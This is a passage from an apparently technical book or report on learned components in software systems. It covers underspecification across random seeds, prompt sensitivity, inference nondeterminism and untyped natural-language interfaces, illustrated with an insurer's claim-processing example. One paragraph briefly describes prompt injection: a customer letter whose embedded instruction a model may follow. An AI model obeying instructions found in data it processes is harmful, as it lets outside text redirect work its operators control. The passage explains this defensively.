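The second equation is the first doubled, so the pair has infinitely many solutions. The weights (200, 30), (500, 0) and (0, 50) all fit both equations, and testing on held-out claims from the same year can't distinguish them. But for a single room with 40 square metres of wet floor, they predict €1,400, €500 and €2,000.

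This differs from a plain mismatch between training data and real use. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks were such good evidence in the training pictures that a model needed them to get the best score. Retraining would not help, because every new model would learn to use the ink and fail in the same way on pictures without it. In the repair-cost example, by contrast, the weights (200, 30) may be right for every claim, but the others fit the data equally well. The insurer therefore learns little about a replacement model by testing the current one on unusual claims.

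Underspecification also occurs in models much simpler than neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues demonstrate it in a standard epidemic model with two fitted numbers, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so data from that period determine only this difference. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. But with the first pair, about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second, about 4.5 percent. Large networks are more prone to the problem because they often have more parameters than training examples, which guarantees that the data cannot determine all of the parameters.

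### Fifty versions of one image classifier

D'Amour and colleagues trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, 50 times on ImageNet and changed only the seed. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger classifier already trained on a much bigger collection of pictures. All 30 started from the same pretrained parameters and differed only in their fine-tuning. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to check behaviour that the in-distribution test doesn't. Some used distorted ImageNet pictures, and another used ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar kinds of objects in varied settings and positions.

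| Test pictures | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: average accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The standard deviations, in percentage points, show how far a typical model's score was from the average. For ResNet-50, the spread on pixelated pictures was 24 times the spread on ordinary ones. A model's ImageNet score was also little help in predicting its score on distorted pictures, since every correlation was compatible with zero. A developer who picked the model with the highest ImageNet score from the 50 would have had no good reason to expect it to do best on pixelated pictures.

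However, several of the spreads are small in absolute terms, at 0.3 points for brightness and 0.2 for ObjectNet. Even on pixelated pictures, where average accuracy fell by 56 points and all 50 models did badly, the seed made a difference of only a few points. D'Amour and colleagues reply that changing seeds explores only a small part of F*, and that other choices, such as the training algorithm or the number of examples per step, would probably reveal more variation. That is plausible, but an engineer who changes the training algorithm knows she has made a change.

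Models with similar average accuracy can also differ on particular pictures. Two ResNet-50 models with almost identical accuracies gave different labels to 16 percent of ImageNet pictures on average. On ObjectNet, they disagreed on 51 percent of pictures. Comparing these figures is somewhat misleading, because the ObjectNet test covered only 113 of ImageNet's classes. The models disagreed on 24.5 percent of the ImageNet pictures from those classes.

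Most of the remaining increase may reflect harder pictures. The models mislabelled 24 percent of ImageNet and 74 percent of ObjectNet, and on both the disagreement rate was about two thirds of the error rate. This fits an earlier finding, cited in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), that on familiar data the disagreement between two seeds closely tracks the error rate, as long as the models' combined confidence matches how often they are right. Disagreement on ObjectNet is therefore weak evidence that unfamiliar pictures make the seed more important. A statistical test of the accuracies provides better evidence. The small spread on ObjectNet was larger than randomly scattered errors would produce (p = 0.002), whereas the spread on ImageNet was not (p = 0.203).

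### Cameras, skin types and pronouns

The same experiment on a medical model gave a result with more obvious practical importance. D'Amour and colleagues made ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting values for fine-tuning. They tested the models on the camera types used for the training pictures and on one new type. Prediction quality varied more between models on the new camera (p = 0.007), even after allowing for its smaller sample of 287 pictures.

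They also compared the calibration of two of the models. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 30 percent of the patients it gives a 30 percent risk have the disease. The two models had nearly identical calibration on the familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. If a clinic refers every patient above a certain risk to a specialist, a cutoff that suits the first model may be wrong for the second, and testing on photographs from the old cameras would not reveal this.

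The evidence from dermatology is weaker. Ten versions of a network that classifies skin conditions seemed to vary more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. Small groups vary more by chance, so D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much variation chance would create. Only one of the four skin types they tested varied noticeably more than the shuffled groups (p = 0.03), while the other three had p-values of 0.29, 0.42 and 0.54. If the four tests were independent, chance would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower about 11 percent of the time. The researchers call these statistics exploratory, and the results are a reason to check further.

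For language, the researchers used BERT, a model with 340 million parameters. They trained it from scratch with five seeds and fine-tuned each of the five versions 20 times per task. One task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and all 100 models got between 96.0 and 96.5 percent right. The stress test used sentences that mentioned a profession, and the researchers measured how strongly each model's answers correlated with the actual share of women in that profession. The wording of each sentence was enough to find the right answer without relying on gender stereotypes. The correlation still ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models, and accuracy on the ordinary task hardly predicted it.

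In another task, models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their accuracy varied by only about one percentage point on the standard test, but by far more on most of the stress tests. Models that did better on the standard test did tend to do somewhat better on sentences with spelling mistakes, with rank correlations of about 0.4. Differences between the five original versions often persisted after fine-tuning. If an insurer fine-tunes a published model, the result may therefore depend partly on a random seed that somebody else chose.

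### Accuracy on the line

The most important evidence on the other side comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds, including very simple ones, and compared each model's accuracy on familiar data with its accuracy on data from a different source. In many cases the results lay close to a straight line on a transformed scale:

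Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the same bell-curve conversion that randomized smoothing uses. For 219 models tested on a re-creation of the ImageNet test set, the line accounted for 99.6 percent of the variation in accuracy on the new pictures. For 162 models tested on satellite photographs taken several years after the training ones, it accounted for 98.4 percent. Where such a line exists, developers can predict a model's accuracy on the new data fairly well from its accuracy on the ordinary test.

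This result need not contradict that of D'Amour and colleagues, because Miller and colleagues included models that ranged from poor to excellent, whereas D'Amour and colleagues looked at models with almost equal scores. As a rough illustration that ignores the transformation, suppose the accuracies of all the models on new data have a standard deviation of 15 points, and a typical model lies 1 point off the line. The line then explains 1 − 1²/15², or about 99.6 percent, of the variation. A deviation of 1 point is barely visible on a chart of all the models, but it is ten times the spread among the ResNet-50 models on ImageNet. The line also describes only averages, so it cannot predict which pictures a retrained model will get wrong.

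Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions to this pattern. They tested models for detecting tumours in tissue samples on samples from a new hospital. Models with 95 percent accuracy on familiar hospitals scored from about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing, to 95 percent on the new one. The differences remained large after they averaged the scores for each kind of model over ten training runs, so the seed was not the only cause. The pattern was also weak for small pictures with random noise added, where the line explained only 44 percent of the variation, compared with 93 percent when the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures.

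The relationship can even reverse. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the models that do better on familiar data do worse on new data. Developers can use the ordinary test as a guide if they have already seen a straight-line relationship between the two accuracies for a similar change in the data. For a change that nobody has tested, they don't know which pattern to expect.

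### Does scale reduce the effect?

BERT and ResNet-50 are small and old by current standards, and larger models might differ less from one seed to the next. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied this with ten seeds at each of five sizes of language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was mostly stable across seeds. The answers to individual questions were less so. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

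κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of questions on which two models agree, and c is the share expected by chance. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If each question has four equally popular options, c is 0.25, and two models would give the same answer to about 62 percent of the questions. Some of this disagreement no doubt comes from guessing, since small models find many questions hard. But two of the ten runs at the largest size also had unusual accuracy after sudden jumps in the loss during training, so greater size did not prevent such runs.

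*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) used the same set of models but compared the probabilities they assigned to every possible next word or word fragment. Early in training, models with different seeds became more alike. They then grew apart as they learned to use context, although each was still improving. After that, the larger models slowly became more similar again, though faster than the smaller ones. The smallest models ended training about as different from one another as they had started. This is the most direct evidence that scale helps, but the benefit was uneven. The models converged well on common words and grammatical words but remained far apart on rare words. An insurer would care most about the rarer words, such as those for unusual causes of damage.

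The largest models in both comparisons have 410 million parameters, which makes them far smaller than current commercial models. Van der Wal and colleagues mention that Madaan and colleagues trained ten versions of a 7-billion-parameter model in 2024 but did not release the copies saved during training.

The competition entry *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a larger, fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, whose score seemed to improve by the equivalent of 14 test items out of 1,000 as its training set grew. With three fresh seeds, the average improvement disappeared. Models that differed only in their seed disagreed on 16 to 32 of the 1,000 items, a much lower rate than among the ResNet-50 models. But these models all began with the same pretrained parameters, and the tasks are different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The comparison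 with BiT has the same limitation, because its versions also shared a starting point. They disagreed about only 6.4 percent of ImageNet pictures, but on pictures with changed contrast their accuracy varied more than that of the smaller ResNet-50 models.

Other recent results are mixed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between fine-tuning runs was roughly twice the usual error bar, which accounts only for the choice of test questions. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that measures of cognitive bias varied moderately across three seeds, slightly more than scores on a general knowledge test did. D'Amour and colleagues would expect this difference, because developers usually train and select models for knowledge and not for a particular level of bias.

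*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) found much more stability in how well language models learned grammar. The gap between the best and worst of three seeds was typically 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it exceeded 0.16 in a tenth of cases. Models with similar scores can still make different errors. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of language models with 300 million parameters hardly varied between seeds. Yet averaging several such models' predictions gave better predictions, which could not happen if the models all predicted the same thing.

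Greater scale therefore probably makes retrained models more alike on common inputs, but it is unclear how far this extends to rare inputs in the largest models. A new commercial version is normally trained with new data and methods, not just a new seed, so its errors will probably change at least as much as they would if only the seed had changed.

### A rule built around one model's errors

Most of these experiments test a model on its own, so they reveal failures in single components. An interaction becomes possible when another part of the system relies on the particular way a model fails. A programmer's rule, like the clerk's double-checks, can end up checking the wrong cases after the model is updated.

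Suppose the insurer's network misreads the date on 200 of 10,000 claims, and 150 of those claims include a repair invoice. A programmer notices this and adds a rule that sends every claim with an invoice to a clerk, so only 50 wrong dates reach the payment rule. The insurer later retrains the network, and the new version also misreads 200 claims, but only 50 of them include an invoice. The network is still 98 percent accurate and the programmer's rule still works as before, but 150 wrong dates now reach the payment rule, three times as many as before the retraining.

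The change in this example is larger than a new seed alone is likely to cause. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy was about 85 percent with every seed. Two models gave the same answer on 94.8 percent of the questions. Both were right on 82.4 percent, so both were wrong on 12.4 percent. Each model was wrong on about 15 percent, so roughly 83 percent of one model's errors recurred in the other. At that rate, 166 of the insurer's 200 errors would recur and 34 would be replaced by new ones. In the worst case, where the rule had caught all 34 errors that disappeared and caught none of the new ones, the number of wrong dates reaching payment would rise from 50 to 84.

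On COPA, a harder task, two models gave the same answer only 68 percent of the time. But the models' accuracy varied widely between seeds, presumably because some runs had barely learned the task. A developer would notice such low accuracy in ordinary testing, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of replacing a model with an equally accurate one.

The experiment by D'Amour and colleagues that comes closest to a connected system used a network that estimates hospital patients' risk of acute kidney injury over the next 48 hours, and a threshold that turns each estimate into a decision. To check whether the network relied on hospital routines as well as on the patients' condition, the researchers shifted the recorded time of day for all the data and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. Many decisions flipped, and in two networks that differed only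 in their random seed, most of the flips occurred for different patients or at different times. A hospital that had studied how one network responds to a new blood-test schedule would therefore have learned little about how its replacement would respond. The researchers made these changes to stored records, though, so the experiment doesn't show how staff or other software would have reacted.

These results are good evidence that an in-distribution score is not enough to make a learned component replaceable, and being replaceable is part of being a module. They don't measure how often a replacement disrupts a complete system, and they include no rule-based components for comparison. Two programmers who wrote code to pass the same tests would also produce programs that behave differently on inputs the tests don't cover. But programmers rarely start again. They can change one line and keep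 the rest, whereas retraining from a new random start sets every parameter afresh. Developers can avoid some of the resulting changes in behavior by keeping the old parameters or starting the next round of training from them.

They can also average the predictions of several retrained models, called an ensemble, so that the result depends less on any one seed. D'Amour and colleagues found that averaging ResNet-50 models improved accuracy on ordinary and distorted pictures. On pixelated pictures, however, even the average of all 50 models never beat the best single model. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) proposes more targeted methods, such as finding groups of similar cases on which equally accurate models disagree and correcting the biased predictions there.

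More simply, the insurer could run two retrained models and send a claim to a clerk whenever the models give different dates. At the rates Zhou and colleagues found for yes-or-no questions, about 5 percent of cases would go to the clerk, but this would catch only about one in six of either model's errors. Both models would make the remaining errors, and models from different developers can also share errors.

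Developers who know which behaviour they want can build it into the training. D'Amour and colleagues trained a version of the kidney network without the time of day as an input, and it did just as well on the ordinary test. But somebody first had to suspect that the network was using the time of day.

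## Experiments on rewording and reformatting prompts

Rewriting a prompt can change a language model's answers even if the new version asks for the same thing and the model's parameters stay the same. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity. It differs from leaving a requirement out of the prompt, since both versions contain the same requirements, and from adversarial examples, since an ordinary user might make these changes without thinking.

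Programmers usually know which edits to conventional code are harmless, such as adding a blank line between two functions, but researchers have to run experiments to find out which edits to a prompt are harmless.

### Measuring the spread

The best-known experiment, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), used 53 tasks in which a model chooses from a fixed set of answers. Each prompt contained an instruction, one or more solved examples and a new question. The researchers kept the examples and their order fixed and varied only the layout, such as the separator after a label, the spacing between fields, the numbering style and the capitalization ("Answer:" might become "ANSWER:"). They generated the layouts from a small hand-written grammar, which ensured that two versions differed only in such details.

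If m(pᵢ) is the model's accuracy on the same questions with layout pᵢ, then

spread = max m(pᵢ) − min m(pᵢ)

The largest spread was 76 percentage points, for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023, but this figure is now mainly of historical interest. The median spread, with ten layouts per task, was 7.5 points. For GPT-3.5, tested with 320 layouts, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56.

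Spread is a slightly awkward measure because it grows with the number of layouts tested. If accuracies follow a bell curve, the gap between the best and worst layouts will average about 3.1 standard deviations for 10 layouts and 4.1 for 30. Chance would also produce some spread even if all layouts were equally good. If a model had an independent 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly under each of ten layouts, its scores would have a standard deviation of 1.6 points and a spread of about 5. In practice, a model gives many of the same answers under different layouts, so chance contributes less than that. It can't explain a spread of 76 points, but it may explain part of the median spread.

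Sclar and colleagues also found that a layout that suits one model may not suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one layout, there was a 14 percent chance that the other model would lead by at least two points with a different layout. An insurer that tunes its prompt's layout may therefore be tuning it to one model, which is another reason why replacing the model can cause trouble.

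*A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied only the character between the solved examples in the prompt, trying 30 characters such as commas, hashtags and question marks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from history to mathematics, the choice of character changed accuracy by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. On a test of common sense, the spread was larger for the 70-billion-parameter Llama (40 points) than for the 8-billion one (29.1 points).

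The accuracy of GPT-4o, a commercial model, on MMLU ranged from 78.6 percent with "@" as the separator to 33.0 percent with "?", a spread of 45.6 points. The average over all the characters was 69.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 8.8, so the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. A developer who switched between two of the other characters would usually have seen a much smaller change. Naming the separator in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 14.2 points, but a developer has to know about the problem before she can use this remedy.

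### A proposed mechanism

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account of why two prompts with the same meaning can lead to different answers. A model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and each layer transforms that list. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for the two prompts at some layer, and let π(y | h) be the probability that the model gives to the right answer y. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the function as a straight line near h₀, gives

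log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇ log π(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

This is the same kind of approximation as the earlier one for retraining, except that here the input changes and the parameters stay fixed. The product on the right can't be larger than the length of the gradient times the distance between the hidden states:

|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log π(y | h₀)‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

If the gradient has length 0.05 and the distance is 10, the log probability can change by up to 0.5. An answer with a probability of 60 percent under the first prompt could then fall to 36 percent under the second, and another answer might become more likely.

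Liu and Chu found that language models of up to 4 billion parameters moved prompts with the same meaning further apart, whereas an ideal model would bring them close together. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between such prompts grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank across the layers, but not enough to offset the growing distance, so the bound grew too. They contrast this with an image classifier, whose middle layers brought pictures of the same class closer together.

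The account is plausible but incomplete. A high bound allows a large change but doesn't cause one, and a straight-line approximation is least reliable when the two points are far apart. The image classifier also isn't directly comparable, because Liu and Chu scaled its lists to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 is possible only without that scaling. They also found that forcing the distance to zero at a chosen layer reduced sensitivity. This supports their account, but some reduction was almost guaranteed because the later layers then received more similar numbers.

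### Rigid scoring and rigid programs

Much of the measured sensitivity may come from how researchers mark the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 versions of each prompt and marked the answers both with the usual rigid methods and with a second language model. For multiple-choice questions, a rigid scoring program may compare the probabilities of the listed options rather than use the model's written answer. For other questions, it may search for particular words. The second language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

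With rigid scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B on a set of school science questions ranged from 25 to 90 percent depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points with the judge. (Hua and colleagues also give a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, but 12 scores with that standard deviation can't be more than about 2.5 points apart, so 17 is probably a misprint for 1.7.) Rankings of the four open models also became far more consistent. Sclar and colleagues found even larger spreads when they required the output to begin with the expected answer, which fits this explanation.

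Human markers checked the answers to 300 questions, each asked with all 12 prompts. For 73 percent of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong, which Hua and colleagues take to mean that wording has little effect. For the other 27 percent, and for almost half of the graduate-level science questions, some prompts led to a right answer and others to a wrong one. One differing answer out of 12 was enough to put a question in this group, however. The markers' overall agreement score, a version of the kappa measure used for random seeds, implies that two prompts picked at random differed in correctness on at most 9 percent of the questions. Even so, a steady average can hide changes in individual answers, as it can when developers retrain a model.

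The objection also has less force when another program reads the output, because that program may be as rigid as the scoring. Suppose the insurer's payment rule requires dates like 2026-03-12, and the model starts to return "12 March 2026" after someone rewords the prompt. A human judge would accept that date, but the rule rejects it and the claim goes to a clerk. If the model returns "03/12/2026" instead, the rule might read it as December 3. The payment can then be wrong even though the model found the right date and the rule has not changed. A mismatch that counts as a scoring artifact in an experiment is an unplanned interaction between two parts in a working system.

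Not all of the artifact carries over to programs that use a model's output, because few of them compare the probabilities of answers that the model didn't give. A better parser can remove much of the rest. For mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used a scoring program that simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, and its results were about as steady as the judge's. Tools that force the output into a fixed structure should help in the same way. These fixes leave the part of prompt sensitivity that changes the meaning of the answer.

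Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, still found considerable variation when a model did the marking. They wrote ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, had the commercial model Qwen-plus answer all 132,000 prompts, including the originals, and had another model score the answers from 1 to 100. But some variants contained typing errors, unrelated historical trivia or deliberately vague wording, so they didn't all preserve the meaning. Some of the variation in scores could also come from the judging model.

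Xie and colleagues report a "scaling law" in which instructions with higher average scores show less variation in score across their variants. This is partly an effect of the scale, since scores that average 97 out of 100 have little room to vary. More usefully, they found that adding precise technical terms and explicit directions to prompts reduced the variance by 40.7 percent for code-writing tasks without lowering the average score.

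### Open models and training

In the broadest recent comparison, *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. The model could repeat the statement or rely on what it had learned in training. Phrasing alone changed how often a model relied on its training by up to 95 percentage points, though the abstract gives 80. The largest gap, in Qwen3-14B, was between a plain question and a sentence to complete that began with "Of course". That phrase arguably hints at common knowledge, so the two versions don't mean quite the same thing.

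The researchers also inserted a passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question. In one older model with 2.8 billion parameters, 128 tokens (words or parts of words) of this text raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29 to 93 percent. In some newer models, it lowered the share by up to 39 percentage points. An insurer's prompt may contain an unusual policy condition that contradicts what most policies say. If someone later adds an unrelated paragraph, a model of this kind might start or stop ignoring the condition, depending on the model.

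Developers can train models to be less sensitive to a question's format. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, also wrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. GLM4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, answered only 12.1 percent of the questions correctly in all four formats. After training on all four, it did so for 19.6 percent. Training only on multiple-choice questions helped little and sometimes made the model less consistent. Adding the other formats for about 30 percent of the training questions was often enough to get most of the gain.

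These formats also differ in difficulty. A guess is right half the time on a true-or-false question and almost never on an open one, so low consistency partly reflects missing knowledge. Liu and colleagues account for this by dividing the share of items solved in all four formats by the share solved in at least one. That ratio rose by 35 percent, while the share solved in all four formats rose by 62 percent. The rest of the gain came from solving more items in at least one format.

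A master's thesis by Sadrieh (2026), *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that on average 54 percent of the variability per question came from the combination of a particular prompt with a particular question. One wording was rarely best for every question, so a developer can't solve the problem by finding the best wording once.

Sadrieh traces part of the problem to training. When a model trains on several wordings at once, they often push the same parameter in opposite directions. This happened for 57 percent of the parameters. Suppose three wordings would change a parameter by +3, +2 and −2. Ordinary training applies the average, +1. One of Sadrieh's methods averages only the changes in the majority direction, which gives +2.5. It also discards very small changes. This method nearly halved the variance per question in models that he retrained in full, with little loss of accuracy,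 but the tests covered only four models.

### The same prompt twice

A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt. The most obvious cause is deliberate randomness, which developers control with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable next token, but its answers can still vary. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained why.

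The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server normally processes requests from several users in a batch. When the batch is small, the server may split a long sum between processors that would otherwise be idle, which changes the order of the additions. This slightly changes the scores of possible next tokens. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, the change may affect which one is chosen, and all the text after it can differ.

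The laboratory sent the same request 1,000 times at a temperature of zero to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. It got 80 different answers, which matched for the first 102 tokens, according to the blog post *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*. A summary on OpenAI's forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that all 1,000 answers were the same when the researchers used routines that always add numbers in the same order.

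This is a good example of a hidden interaction in Perrow's sense. Strangers' requests can change the insurer's answer because they share a server with the insurer's request, although no information passes between them. Any program that splits long sums can have the same rounding problem, but a rule that copies a date from a form has no sums to split. The effect is probably small when the answer is a single date, but a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers has many more opportunities to reach a near tie.

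The fix makes the server slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), by the developers of a widely used server program, reports an average slowdown of 34 percent, compared with 61.5 percent for the laboratory's original version. Giving identical answers to identical prompts also doesn't make a model less sensitive to wording. A fully repeatable model can still consistently give one date for "Find the date of loss" and another for "What is the date of loss?"

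To separate the two effects, researchers need several wordings and several runs of each. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, divide the variance of a model's answers into three parts:

total variance = variance between intents + variance between wordings + variance between runs

Translating each prompt through a series of languages and back into English produced the different wordings. Among five Llama and Gemma models, what the user wanted usually accounted for a larger share of the variance in the larger models, though the gains were uneven and often modest. Larger models also tended to be more sensitive to wording. The shares add up to 100 percent, so the shares from user intent and wording can both rise only if the share from repeated runs falls.

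A factor with a small share of the variance can still affect a decision. Suppose a model estimates the repair costs of two claims, with two wordings and two runs of each. For the first claim, it returns €990 and €1,010 with one wording, and €1,090 and €1,110 with the other. For the second claim, every figure is €1,000 higher. The total variance is 252,600, of which 250,000 comes from the difference between the claims, 2,500 from the wording and 100 from the repeated runs. The wording accounts for only 1 percent of the variance, although changing it shifts each estimate by €100. The repeated runs account for only 0.04 percent, but with the first wording, one run puts the first claim below the €1,000 limit for immediate payment and the other puts it above.

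### Are leading models still affected?

Rewording the prompt hardly affected how leading models from 2025 did on clear exam questions. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test to eight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Ku used three prompts: a plain request for the answer, an instruction to act as an expert and work through the options, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. GPT-5 scored between 98.6 and 98.8 percent with all three, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8 and 98.0. Statistical tests showed that the differences between prompts were smaller than two percentage points.

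Scores this high also limit how many answers can switch between right and wrong. GPT-5 made about 12 mistakes with the first prompt and at most 15 with each of the others, so changing from the first prompt to another could have switched at most 27 answers. Ku couldn't show that two small models, which scored around 60 percent, were equally steady. But their scores didn't differ significantly between prompts either, and it is harder to show that scores stay within such a narrow margin at that accuracy.

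A less clear-cut task gave a different result. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of gene statistics and asked for the top 20 genes, using two similar prompts. Each model ran each prompt ten times, and repeated runs of the same prompt gave nearly identical lists. Riasat compared the lists from the two prompts with the Jaccard index, the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on either. It was 0.74 for GPT-5.2, 0.08 for Gemini 3 and 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5. For lists of 20 genes, an index of 0.74 corresponds to 17 shared genes and 0.08 to only 3.

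Gemini 3 would have looked perfectly reliable in a test that only repeated one prompt. But Riasat acknowledges that one prompt emphasized statistical significance and the other emphasized effect size, so part of the difference between their results may be a reasonable response to a different request. Consistency also doesn't show that a list is right. In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 returned 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table.

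Leading models are therefore still affected by changes a user might consider minor, but there is little evidence on how they respond to changes that truly preserve the meaning. All three models in Riasat's study date from late 2025. Nobody seems to have published a test of separators or capital letters on the leading models of 2026, or a version of Ku's experiment with questions those models often get wrong.

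Another gap in the experiments is agents, which use tools and carry out many steps. The review *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that sensitivity has moved rather than disappeared, and that newer models may respond to the requested output format, the order of a conversation or the tools available. It doesn't measure the size of these effects. Measuring them would be harder than comparing exam answers, because two runs of an agent can reach the same result by different steps, and some of those steps may alter files or send messages that other programs act on.

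## Natural language as an interface between programs

A reworded prompt, a retrained network or an ordinary bug can change the date that the insurer's payment rule receives. Engineers catch many such changes at typed interfaces between programs, where a machine checks each message before the next program uses it. At an untyped interface, no machine checks a message's form or meaning. Language models have made it easy to connect programs with ordinary sentences, whose form and meaning are both hard to check.

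### What a typed interface checks

Suppose the payment rule accepts only a record with four fields. The policy number must match a fixed pattern, the date must exist in the calendar, the cause must come from a list of twelve, and the amount must be a positive number of euros. If the program that reads claims sends "early May" as the date, the check fails and the claim goes to a clerk. The check works the same way whether rules or a network produced the record.

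Suppose the reading program sends a sentence instead: "A pipe went in early May and the customer is out about twelve hundred." The payment rule now needs another program to find the date and the amount. The sentence gives no exact day and doesn't specify whether the amount is in euros or Swiss francs. At a typed interface, a programmer can prevent that confusion by giving each currency its own type, so that adding francs to euros stops the program with an error. "A pipe went" isn't on the list of causes, so something has to decide whether it means a burst or a slow leak, which the policy may treat differently.

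Natural language can also blur the boundary between data and instructions. When a conventional program looks up a customer in a database, it can send the command and the customer's name separately, so the database treats the name as a name even if it looks like a command. For decades, attackers have exploited programs that combine the two. A language model receives its instructions and the customer's letter as one stretch of text. If the letter contains "Please use the date on the plumber's invoice", which the customer wrote for a clerk, the model may follow that instruction. Developers can mark the letter's boundaries and train models to ignore instructions inside it, but this only makes the mistake less likely.

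Conventional software has weak interfaces too. Ariane 5's main computer steered by diagnostic data, which a check on the type of message could have prevented. On Qantas flight 72, values were mislabelled, and a check on form alone would probably have let them through.

The same thing can happen to the insurer with a fully typed record. Suppose a customer whose policy began on April 1 writes that a pipe had been dripping since March and ruined the kitchen floor. A plumber mended the pipe on May 12 for €940, which the customer has paid. The customer is claiming for the floor, which will cost €3,800. The language model returns this record:

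| Field | Value returned | Check that it passes | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy number | H-20417 | Matches the pattern | H-20417 |
| Date of loss | 2026-05-12 | Real date, not in the future | A day in March |
| Cause | Water damage | On the list | Water damage |
| Amount | €940 | Positive number of euros | €3,800 |

The date and the amount both appear in the letter, so even a program that compared the record with the letter would find nothing wrong. The record lists a covered loss of less than €1,000 during the policy, so the payment rule triggers an immediate payment of €940. If either the date or the amount had been correct, the claim would have gone to a clerk.

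### Requirements that a prompt leaves out

The insurer might have prevented this by telling the model which date and which amount it wanted. A prompt is underspecified when it omits requirements that matter to its author or users. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied how models handle these omissions. (Kästner, who also wrote about combining learned models, is a co-author.) They collected 60 requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. The requirements came from existing prompts and a language model's suggestions, and three people picked the ones they considered important. In the main experiment, each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements for its task. Short programs or a second language model judged whether each output met each requirement. The judging model agreed with people 95.6 percent of the time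 on a sample that both checked.

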